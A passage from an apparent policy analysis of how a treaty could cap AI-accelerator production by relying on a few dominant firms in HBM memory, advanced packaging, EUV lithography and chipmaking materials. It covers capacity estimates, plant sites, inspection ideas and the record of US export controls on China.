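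A memory cap therefore needs all three makers, even if it is meant to last only a year or two. China's CXMT, which had 9 per cent of the DRAM market in the third quarter, is a possible fourth. If SK Hynix refused to comply, one partial remedy would be for TSMC to stop selling it the base dies for its HBM4. Samsung makes its own base dies on its 4-nanometre process, as 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, so TSMC could not put the same pressure on Samsung.

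### Seven to nine sites

No published list covers every HBM plant, so the count here is rough. The table starts from the three companies' DRAM sites as listed in The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous guide to the supply chain. It leaves out one site on that list, a Samsung plant in Xi'an that makes flash memory, and adds the province where Samsung assembles its HBM stacks.

| Company | Sites | Country or territory |
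|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon, Cheongju | South Korea |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong; assembly in South Chungcheong | South Korea |
| Micron | Taichung | Taiwan |
| Micron | Hiroshima | Japan |
| Micron | Boise | United States |
| Micron | Singapore | Singapore |

The total is nine sites if South Chungcheong counts as one, or seven without Boise and Singapore. Micron has been expanding its HBM production in Taiwan. Samsung has been enlarging two fabs at Pyeongtaek, P3 and P4, and is building a third, P5, for 2027 or 2028.

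Most of Micron's HBM wafers probably come from Taiwan and Japan. Either government could halt a plant on its own territory even if the United States did not join the agreement. South Korea's two firms make their HBM wafers in South Korea, so no other government has the same power over them.

Inspectors would find HBM easier to distinguish from other products than accelerator logic, because ordinary DRAM does not go through the same thinning and stacking. Trade records would also help. Bernstein estimated each firm's HBM sales from South Korea's public regional export figures, using South Chungcheong for Samsung and two other provinces for SK Hynix. A customs service with the underlying declarations could make much better estimates, though export records miss any stacks that stay in the country.

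### Accelerators with less HBM, or none

Chip designers are already looking for ways to use less HBM. Nvidia planned to give its Rubin Ultra GPU, due in 2027, up to a terabyte, but it has been testing versions with 192 and 256 gigabytes, according to *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나* (권, 2026). At those sizes, the same memory would equip four or five times as many GPUs as originally planned, but only 1.5 to 2 times as many as with the 384 gigabytes TrendForce had expected. Nvidia is also considering shorter stacks and the older HBM4, which are easier to make, so a holdout with mediocre stacking skills could supply them.

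Some accelerators use no HBM, and one kind relies instead on ordinary graphics memory, which is much slower. At the 10 gigabits a second per connection that Nvidia asked for, one HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, and eight stacks move about 20. The graphics memory on Nvidia's best workstation card moves 1.8 terabytes a second in total. A language model has to read most of its parameters to write each word or part of a word. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the card could do this at most 26 times a second, and a GPU with eight HBM4 stacks almost 300 times.

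The gap matters less when the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it reads, as when it processes a long prompt or answers many users at once. Cards with graphics memory are therefore useful for running small and medium-sized models, but they are a poor choice for training the largest ones, which takes thousands of chips and several times more memory than the finished model needs.

The other kind keeps the model in memory on the logic die. This memory is faster than HBM, so these chips produce each user's response very quickly, but it takes up a lot of silicon. The first chip from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia now uses, holds about 230 megabytes, so the same 70-gigabyte model needs more than 300 of them. The design therefore needs fewer memory stacks but far more logic wafers.

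Their market share in 2026 is difficult to establish because Epoch AI does not track Groq or its competitor SambaNova in its component estimates, and chips without HBM do not appear in HBM sales. For 2025, Akimitsu attributes about 86 per cent of AI accelerators to a single firm. Much larger suppliers that use HBM shared the remaining 14 per cent with the independent makers of HBM-free chips, which probably had a few per cent at most.

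That could change now that Nvidia has its own Groq line. In June the company was in talks with Samsung about making the next model, the LP40, at Samsung's foundry, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). A memory cap would not affect such a chip, and only a cap on logic that included Samsung would stop its production. Inspectors who identify accelerators by their large HBM capacity, as the draft treaty's notes suggest, would also need another way to identify it.

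## Advanced packaging: one dominant firm and a growing group of alternatives

Packaging lines join an accelerator's logic dies to its HBM stacks. In 2025 TSMC owned nearly all the lines that could do this, but it could not keep up with demand and its customers looked for other packagers. Packaging is therefore less concentrated now than the 2025 figures suggest. Those figures made it look like the easiest layer to control.

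### Interposers and bridges

In an ordinary package, chips sit on a substrate, a small circuit board with copper wiring. The wires are too thick and too far apart for HBM. An HBM4 stack needs about 2,000 connections for data alone to run at full speed, so a GPU with eight stacks needs about 16,000. CoWoS makes room for them by placing the logic dies and memory side by side on an interposer, where the wiring is much finer and only has to cross a short gap.

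The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. TrendForce estimates that it can hold two large logic chips and eight HBM stacks, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*. Anything bigger runs into manufacturing limits. According to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an overview by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, large silicon interposers warp easily, and each costs over $100, more than half the cost of the packaging.

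CoWoS-L gets around this with a mostly organic interposer that uses small silicon bridges to provide dense wiring only where two chips meet. Nvidia and AMD already use it for their accelerators, and TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to follow in 2027. Epoch AI's *Methodology* prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, compared with $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer. A third version, CoWoS-R, has no silicon in the interposer, and Nvidia uses it for its Vera server processor.

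Intel's rival technology, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), puts the silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it needs no interposer. 华尔街见闻 puts the saving at 30 to 50 per cent per chip, but signals outside the bridges have to use the substrate's coarser wiring. The newest version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges so that power and signals can come straight up from below. Intel's yield on EMIB-T has passed 90 per cent, compared with over 98 per cent for TSMC's largest current CoWoS packages.

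### Capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures below are analysts' estimates. The TSMC figures up to 2025 are the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses, and the rest come mainly from 华尔街见闻. ASE, the largest independent packaging company, owns SPIL, and Amkor is their American competitor.

| End of year | TSMC, wafers a month | ASE with SPIL | Amkor |
|---|---|---|---|
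| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | | |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | | |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 2027 | 170,000–200,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives the same range for TSMC in 2026. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives the top of the range as a minimum.

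Forecasts of packaging capacity have been much too low. In December 2024 TrendForce reported a prediction of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, and in mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, predicted 88,000. The current estimate is nearly 50% higher. Anyone who uses such a forecast to set a cap should expect a similar error.

At the end of 2026, TSMC has about 72 per cent of the capacity in the table. The investment bank UBS estimates a lower industry total, 160,000 wafers a month, which would reduce TSMC's share to about 69 per cent. The table's figures give an HHI of roughly 5,600, equivalent to 1.8 firms of equal size. Akimitsu's HHI for 2025 was 8,100.

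ASE and Amkor together have capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC supplied 580,000 to 625,000 wafers in total for 2025's accelerators. If an agreement held world output at its 2025 level, ASE and Amkor would have nearly enough capacity to package all of it. In practice they could package somewhat less, because accelerators have become larger and fewer fit on each wafer.

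### Two Epoch AI figures for the same capacity

Epoch AI has published different figures for the share of CoWoS capacity that the four largest designers take. Its analysis of supply constraints gives over 90 per cent in 2025, while its announcement of its components explorer gives roughly 80 to 85 per cent.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different months. Allowing for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, the first analysis counts capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, which includes the worst of the shortage. The second figure covers the period after TSMC's expansion had eased the shortage. In the quarterly estimates in Epoch's methodology, the four designers took 98 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three quarters.

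Weighted by capacity, those quarters average 87 per cent for calendar 2025 and about 89 per cent for the twelve months from November 2024. The earlier start date therefore explains about two percentage points of the difference between the annual figures. The rest probably comes from changes in how Epoch estimates designers' chip inventories.

Both figures are shares of TSMC's capacity alone. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes CoWoS as "essentially controlled by TSMC", which was a reasonable simplification for 2025 but leaves out the lines at ASE and Amkor. The capacity not attributed to the four designers includes chips for other designers, unused lines and errors in the model.

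### Who packages the other 3.7 million

DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), published on 19 November, forecasts that designers will ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8 per cent of them, leaving about 3.7 million for other firms.

Intel is the most likely packager for a large part of these. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, July 2026) reported that Google had chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, code-named Humufish, and TrendForce also expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, more than 40 per cent of them with TPUs. If each of those servers holds four TPUs, Google will need at least 7.4 million TPUs, and Intel could account for the whole remainder by packaging half of them.

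That would be a lot for the first year of a new process, so ASE and Amkor probably package some of the 3.7 million too. They have spare capacity, even with AMD's Venice server processor, their biggest known product of this kind. Venice will need 270,000 wafers in 2027, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 华尔街见闻. That is about a third of what the two companies could process that year. If the forecast counts Chinese accelerators, Chinese packagers will package some too.

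Most of the work ASE and Amkor have won so far is on server processors. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) explains that TSMC gives its CoWoS lines to accelerator customers first, which pushes processor orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. This is why TSMC packages 86 per cent of the accelerators with only about 70 per cent of the capacity. DIGITIMES doesn't expect ASE and SPIL to pass Amkor in capacity until 2027, but the table's estimates already put them ahead, so the split between ASE and Amkor is uncertain.

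### What the alternatives still need from TSMC

ASE and Amkor depend on TSMC mainly for logic dies, since AMD's processors and nearly all accelerators start as TSMC wafers. Much of the two packagers' new business is also overflow orders from customers who could not get enough capacity at TSMC. A cap that applied only to TSMC's packaging lines would increase those orders.

ASE and Amkor depend less on TSMC for interposers. An interposer has wires but usually no transistors, so a foundry with old equipment can make one. Both companies are also concentrating on equivalents of CoWoS-L, which needs only small pieces of silicon, and CoWoS-R, which needs none. DIGITIMES calls these processes "CoWoS-like". Both companies sell versions of their own design, so TSMC probably could not shut them down by withdrawing a licence. TSMC does have some commercial influence over Amkor, which agreed in 2024 to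 package chips for TSMC's customers in Arizona.

Intel makes its own bridges and needs TSMC only for the dies in customers' chips. Its list of possible customers is growing. Amazon is testing EMIB, Nvidia plans to use it in its Feynman generation, and SK Hynix is running tests with Intel to make its memory less dependent on CoWoS. When an analyst asked TSMC's C.C. Wei about this competition in July, he replied that CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). At least for now, Intel is taking orders that TSMC would struggle to fill.

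Samsung needs the least from TSMC. It has advanced logic, HBM and its own interposer process, I-Cube, so it could make a complete accelerator without TSMC or another memory company. Its packaging volume appears to be small. 华尔街见闻 puts capacity outside TSMC at 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and ASE and Amkor account for all of it. But a planner should still count Samsung as a holdout that could supply logic, memory and packaging on its own.

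### How much could escape

If TSMC stopped packaging accelerators but continued to sell logic dies, and ASE and Amkor refused to join the cap, ASE and Amkor's present lines could package 7.2 million accelerators a year, or 28 per cent of the worldwide total DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. With the lines they plan to have by the end of 2027, they could package 11.5 million, or 44 per cent. These estimates assume that they would package as many accelerators per wafer as TSMC, which is about 12. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package about 22.3 million accelerators in 2027, when it should have around 1.9 million wafers of capacity.

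These are upper limits because they assume that both companies would drop every other product. AMD would resist losing its server processors. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's share of TSMC's packaging in 2027. If only half the lines changed over, the figures would be 14 and 22 per cent. However, the figures exclude Intel and Samsung, and a holdout could get more chips from each wafer by choosing smaller ones. Morgan Stanley forecasts that MediaTek, which works with Google on one type of TPU, will need 180,000 wafers in 2027. A supplier cited by 华尔街见闻 expects MediaTek's TPU work to produce about 3.6 million chips, or roughly 20 per wafer.

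Lower yields would reduce a holdout's output much less in packaging than in logic. At Intel's 90 per cent yield, a holdout would produce about 8 per cent less than at TSMC's 98 per cent.

TSMC could close most of this gap by withholding its dies as well. The holdouts would then have only advanced wafers from Samsung, Intel and China's foundries to package, so their spare lines would be of little use. A commitment from TSMC that covers both dies and packaging would therefore be much more effective than one that covers only packaging.

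TSMC will probably keep its technical lead for several years. DIGITIMES's *CoWoS與SoIC共構台積電先進封裝護城河 藉深度整合強化系統級封裝優勢* (2026) describes TSMC as setting the industry's direction in the technologies that will matter most from 2026 to 2030, and TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main way to package AI chips until 2028. But these are forecasts of what customers will choose while TSMC is available. Whether a cap needs other firms to comply depends on how much they could package if TSMC refused. If the estimates for ASE and Amkor are roughly right, packaging stopped depending on one firm during 2026.

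TSMC's next products may not change this. It plans packages with 20 HBM stacks in 2028 and mass production on large rectangular panels in 2028 or 2029. Rivals may be unable to copy them, but a holdout could still use two smaller packages instead of one large one.

### Building a new line

The tools for a packaging line take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. 华尔街见闻 reports waits of more than a year for some bonding and inspection machines. Installation and early yield problems add further delay. Even TSMC had low yields when it introduced CoWoS-L, and had to change one of the masks before yields recovered in late 2024.

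One TSMC plant shows how quickly an experienced company can move. TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux in 2024 and planned to begin small-scale production there at the end of 2025. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post, forecasts that the plant will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would match TSMC's total capacity two years earlier. A company that already had a suitable building and trained staff could perhaps add a useful amount of capacity within 12 to 18 months, but a newcomer would need longer.

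Packaging tools come from more than one supplier, unlike EUV lithography machines, but they are scarce because everyone is ordering them at once. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reported in July that contractors were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new plants, while toolmakers waited for the company to divide up its 2027 orders. TSMC plans to add capacity for 40,000 to 70,000 wafers a month that year. If a cap stopped this expansion, toolmakers could sell the spare machines to ASE and Amkor, whose capacity might then roughly double. A cap on packaging would therefore need either the other packagers or the toolmakers to take part.

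A firm that refused to comply may be limited more by substrates than by tools. DIGITIMES reported a widening substrate shortage at the end of November, and Intel's process makes heavy demands on substrates because they have to hold the bridges.

### Ten sites

TrendForce named TSMC's four main packaging sites in its December 2024 report. The other rows list each company's main sites for this kind of work and are less certain, partly because one location can contain several buildings.

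| Company | Sites | Country or territory |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan | Taiwan |
| ASE with SPIL | Kaohsiung, Taichung area | Taiwan |
| Amkor | Songdo | South Korea |
| Intel | New Mexico | United States |
| Intel | Penang | Malaysia |
| Samsung | South Chungcheong | South Korea |

Samsung also assembles HBM in South Chungcheong, so inspectors covering both layers would have only nine new places to visit. Amkor's and TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona will add to that number. The Chiayi site differs from the others because TSMC is expanding it mainly for SoIC, a process that stacks logic dies on top of each other.

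The five companies that own these sites are based in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea. Both the US and Malaysian governments would have a say over Intel's plant. Capacity is much more concentrated than the number of sites suggests, because the former display factory in Tainan alone should have nearly a third of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the end of the year.

As these plants take on more server processors, inspectors can no longer assume that everything on a CoWoS line is an AI chip. They can easily tell most of the products apart by their memory, because processors such as Venice have no HBM in the package, while most accelerators have several stacks. Inspectors could also compare the number of stacks that arrive at a plant with the number that leave in finished packages or as scrap. At eight stacks per GPU, 80,000 missing stacks would be enough for 10,000 undeclared accelerators.

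## Toolmakers: ASML and the suppliers behind the factories

Foundries, memory makers and packagers buy their machines from other companies. Whether a cap based on today's factories will still hold in a few years depends largely on those suppliers' cooperation. EUV lithography is the most concentrated part of the tool business, with ASML as the only seller.

### How an EUV machine works

Fabs build chips in layers. To pattern a layer, they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it, and then expose it to light in the shape of the circuit. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5.

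Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described how an EUV machine works in an interview in March 2026. The machine releases droplets of tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the last makes it give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a mask, which acts as a stencil for one layer, and more mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. A wafer made on a 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and about 20 of them use EUV.

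Other companies would struggle to copy this because the light source, the mirrors and the moving stages must all work together at that accuracy, and few engineers know how to build them. ASML's *Strategic report* names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors, but only in DUV.

ASML has sole suppliers of its own. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the lasers that hit the tin, respectively. If ASML refused to join a cap, either company could stop it from building new machines once its stock of parts ran out. ASML builds the light source in San Diego, at its subsidiary Cymer, and in Connecticut it builds the stage that moves the mask. The Dutch, German and US governments each control a part that ASML can't buy elsewhere.

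### What a year without deliveries would remove

ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines in the company's 2025 sales, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were a newer, more precise type called High-NA. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30 per cent increase for 2028, to about 110.

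Patel estimates that 3.5 machines running for a year can print enough chips for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five exposures per DRAM wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

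75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which he rounds up.

He also estimates that 250 to 300 machines are already installed. The table starts from the middle of that range and compares the total under ASML's planned output with the total if all deliveries stopped from January 2027. It excludes High-NA machines, retirements and upgrades.

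| End of year | Machines with planned deliveries | Machines if deliveries stop | Shortfall | AI chips those machines could print in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 340 | none | none |
| 2027 | 425 | 340 | 20% | 24 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 535 | 340 | 36% | 56 gigawatts |

The last column assumes that the missing machines would have been used only for AI chips and their memory. If AI chips got only a fifth of machine time, close to their estimated share of advanced wafers in 2027, the first year's missing deliveries would reduce yearly output by about 5 gigawatts.

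The loss could also be larger than the table shows, because the table is based on 75 wafers an hour, well below the speeds ASML advertises. ASML rates its newest standard machine at 230 an hour and the previous model at 160. Real production is slower, since advanced layers often need more light than ASML uses for its ratings. But at 230 an hour, a gigawatt of chips would take only 1.1 machines, and the 85 machines missing in 2027 could have printed 77 gigawatts of chips.

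None of this would reduce output in the first few months. ASML takes each machine apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it, which Patel says takes many months. If that takes six months and a logic wafer takes about four more to become a finished accelerator, withholding a machine today would start to reduce accelerator output in about ten months. For memory, the delay would be closer to 14 months.

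Even then, the 340 remaining machines would keep working. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could print 97 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. Stopping deliveries would therefore limit AI chips only after designers had taken all the capacity they could from phones and PCs. Patel thinks they have little left to take, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that the largest accelerator designers used only 12 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025, which suggests they could take much more. Both can be right about Nvidia's position, since Nvidia can be the largest customer by revenue and still use a small share of the wafers.

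Forecasts of EUV supply have been too low, as they were for packaging. In March Patel expected ASML to make about 80 machines in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. By October ASML was looking for ways to exceed even its plan for 2028, because it expected demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

### Upgrades, parts and service

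An agreement that stopped sales of new machines but allowed upgrades would still allow a large increase in lithography capacity. If ASML upgraded 100 older machines from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, the extra 7,000 wafers an hour would equal the output of 30 new machines, almost half of what ASML can build in 2026.

ASML already does many such upgrades. In 2025, these upgrades shifted a substantial part of its EUV revenue from new machines to its service business, which brought in €8.2 billion that year and more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Resale also needs attention, because a complying fab with idle machines might want to sell them to a holdout. ASML itself sold 25 used lithography machines of all types in those nine months.

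Refusing parts and repairs would reduce the output of a holdout's existing machines. EUV machines need constant maintenance, partly because tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Even with ASML's full support, Patel expects a machine to be out of use about a tenth of the time.

No fab is known to have run a large group of EUV machines without ASML's help, so it is uncertain how soon output would fall under a service ban. If 5 per cent of the working machines broke down for good each month, 74 per cent would still run after six months and 54 per cent after a year. At 15 per cent a month, 38 per cent would still run after six months and 14 per cent after a year. Both rates are hypothetical, but across this range a service ban would cut output from existing fabs within months, long before a stop in deliveries could.

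A holdout could slow the decline by taking parts from idle machines, training its own technicians or hiring former ASML staff. ASML warns investors that customers may do more servicing themselves or find other suppliers. It also reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factory, which suggests that skilled technicians can repair many of them.

Disabling the machines remotely may be faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It would stop production at once, although a holdout that expected a shutdown would probably try to disconnect its machines first.

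ASML's ability to withhold service on its machines gives a cap some power over firms that could otherwise manage alone. Samsung's advanced logic lines, for example, depend on ASML. The threat is weaker against memory makers. Micron makes the DRAM for its HBM4 without EUV, so ASML would have to withhold support for DUV machines as well.

### Chips made without EUV

Accelerators don't strictly need EUV either. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU from 2020, was made with DUV machines, and so are the 7-nanometre chips made in China. Fabs get fine patterns from DUV by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and lowers yields.

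The A100 performs 312 trillion calculations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Patel puts Nvidia's Blackwell at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion in that format and Rubin at about 5,000 trillion. A holdout would need about 16 A100s to match one Rubin on speed alone.

Patel argues that the real disadvantage is larger because big models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Weaker chips send more data over the slow connections. As evidence, he says Blackwell can have about 20 times the throughput of the older Hopper when running certain large models at a set speed for each user.

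However, Hopper and Blackwell both use 5-nanometre-class processes, so better lithography explains little of that gap. Most of it comes from chip design, packaging and networking, and a holdout without EUV could copy some of those improvements. Huawei has already put two dies in one package to make up for its older process. Refusing EUV machines would make a holdout's chips worse and more expensive, but the holdout could still produce some.

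A cap that also covered DUV would require a second company, Nikon, to comply. ASML and Nikon make the most capable DUV machines, immersion scanners. ASML had 91 per cent of that market and Nikon 9 per cent in data from around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. ASML can now build about 130 immersion scanners a year, twice its EUV capacity.

### China's EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype, finished in early 2025, filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Precision mirrors, which ASML gets from Zeiss, were among the main obstacles.

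ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. China should be faster because it knows the approach works and can study ASML's older machines. Patel said in March that China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. He was optimistic about its progress over five to ten years, though he had not yet seen it make its own lithography tools at scale.

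A few Chinese machines would matter less than the first announcement might suggest. If China built 10 a year that worked as well as Patel assumes ASML's do, each year's machines would add about 3 gigawatts of AI chips to annual output, or 1.4 gigawatts if they ran at half the speed. A cap can probably rely on ASML's monopoly until 2028, but probably not into the mid-2030s.

### The other toolmakers

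Besides lithography machines, fabs need equipment to deposit thin films, etch patterns into them, clean the wafers and look for defects. Akimitsu puts the five largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment at 70 per cent of the market. Alongside ASML, the major suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

These companies' shares are much higher for individual types of tool. The figures below come from Lin and describe the market around 2021.

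| Type of tool | Main suppliers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Electrochemical coating | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 100% |
| Coating wafers with photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 96% |
| Dry etching of insulating layers | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 96% |
| Wafer bonding and alignment | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | 96% |
| Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, KLA | 92% |
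| Plasma chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% |
| Dry etching of conducting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 84% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 72% |

The table omits KLA's main business, which is machines that inspect and measure wafers during production. KLA sells more than half of these machines, and fabs need them to find the causes of low yields. A fab could run without new inspection tools but would find it harder to bring a new process to a useful yield.

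The sole suppliers are ASML for EUV machines, Zeiss and Trumpf for the parts inside them, and Lasertec, a Japanese company, for machines that inspect finished EUV masks with EUV light. Most other types of tool have two main suppliers each.

A new advanced fab needs nearly all of these tools, so one missing type can stop it. Both makers of electrochemical coating tools, which lay down the chip's copper wiring, are American, and both main makers of photoresist-coating tools are Japanese. Either the United States or Japan could therefore block most new advanced fabs without Dutch help.

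That power may not last as long as ASML's. Lin points out that some of the tools for which one country has a high market share are fairly simple, so other countries could learn to make them. Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, for example, but several other countries already produce them. Etching machines are harder to make, but the Chinese company AMEC has sold some for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre lines, though not for the finest features.

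### Materials that factories use up

Fabs use up photoresist with every wafer, so if suppliers refused to sell it, existing production lines would stop once their stocks ran out. Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) make most of the advanced resist. It usually keeps for less than a year, so a chipmaker that refused to comply could not store several years' supply. Silicon wafers keep much longer, and Akimitsu finds that five firms make 90 per cent of them.

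Cutting off mask blanks, the coated plates used to make masks, would have a slower effect. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blanks for EUV. A fab can use a finished mask for thousands of wafers, so without new blanks it could keep making its current chips but would struggle to introduce new designs.

Several firms in Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere make the substrates used in chip packaging. Almost all advanced substrates use an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, so its film business is much closer to a single point of control than any substrate maker.

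None of these suppliers can easily limit AI chips without also limiting other chips, because the same photoresist and EUV machines can be used to make phone processors. If ASML or JSR cut off Samsung, Samsung's phone chips would suffer too. Withholding tools and materials is therefore well suited to penalising a firm that breaks an agreement, but too imprecise to set the number of accelerators a complying firm may make.

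### Gallium

China, which is outside this group of suppliers, dominates the production of some inputs. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that refiners extract as a by-product of making alumina from aluminium ore. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 9,804 for gallium, up from 9,401 in 2020, because the last producers outside China stopped producing it. China also makes 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal and 79 per cent of its tungsten.

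China has used this position. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024, though it later suspended the ban. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply.

Akimitsu argues that the price hardly matters. When an input's price rises by 1 per cent, the product's cost rises by 1 per cent times the input's share of that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $30,000 accelerator contained $3 of gallium. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the accelerator would cost $27 more, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent, which the buyer would readily pay. But if no gallium were available and the accelerator could not work without it, the buyer could not get one at any price, so the danger is losing the supply.

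Patel estimates that the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. AI investment would barely slow if ASML doubled its prices, but ASML could slow it a great deal by refusing to sell.

The comparison overstates gallium's importance. The logic dies and memory in an accelerator are silicon, and gallium matters mainly for other parts, such as power-conversion chips and some of the lasers in optical links. Manufacturers can use alternatives for many of these. Because gallium is such a small part of the cost, companies can also afford to store several years' supply, which nobody can do with EUV machine time.

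Producers outside China could also return. Akimitsu notes that gallium is common in aluminium ores and that China's dominance comes from its refineries, not its geology. Alumina refineries in other countries could add equipment to extract gallium, though this would take time. Gallium controls would therefore be less useful for capping accelerator production than for Chinese retaliation if other governments imposed a cap without China's agreement. ASML already lists Chinese mineral controls among the risks to its supply.

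## Export controls on China: a trial of control through few firms

Since 2019 the United States and several allies have tried to keep advanced chipmaking out of China by restricting what a small number of companies may sell there. No government has tried to cap world chip production, so these export controls are the closest thing to a test of control through a few firms.

Export controls are an imperfect test of a production cap because they aim to deny chips to one country, while buyers elsewhere can have as many as they can pay for. In one way, this made the controls harder to enforce than a cap would be. A cap would count accelerators when they left the factory, so smuggling one made within the factory's quota would not break the cap, but it does defeat an export control. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents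 into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

In another way, the export controls were easier to carry out than a cap would be, because TSMC could turn away a Chinese customer and sell the same wafers to an American one. Under a cap, it would lose the sale.

### The rules since 2018

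*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) traces the policy to 2018, when the United States put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list, and Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business. The United States added SMIC to the list in 2020. McGuire, who helped develop the controls at the White House and the State Department, wants the Commerce Department to tighten them.

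The main measures since then are as follows.

| Date | Measure | Firms most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands refuses to license EUV exports to China | ASML |
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced chips, chipmaking tools and Americans' work at advanced Chinese fabs | Nvidia, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| January 2023 | The US, Japan and the Netherlands reach an understanding on tools | ASML, Nikon, Tokyo Electron |
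| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and extends its tool controls to some foreign-made machines | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
| January 2025 | The US makes foundries check who their chips are for | TSMC, Samsung, packagers |
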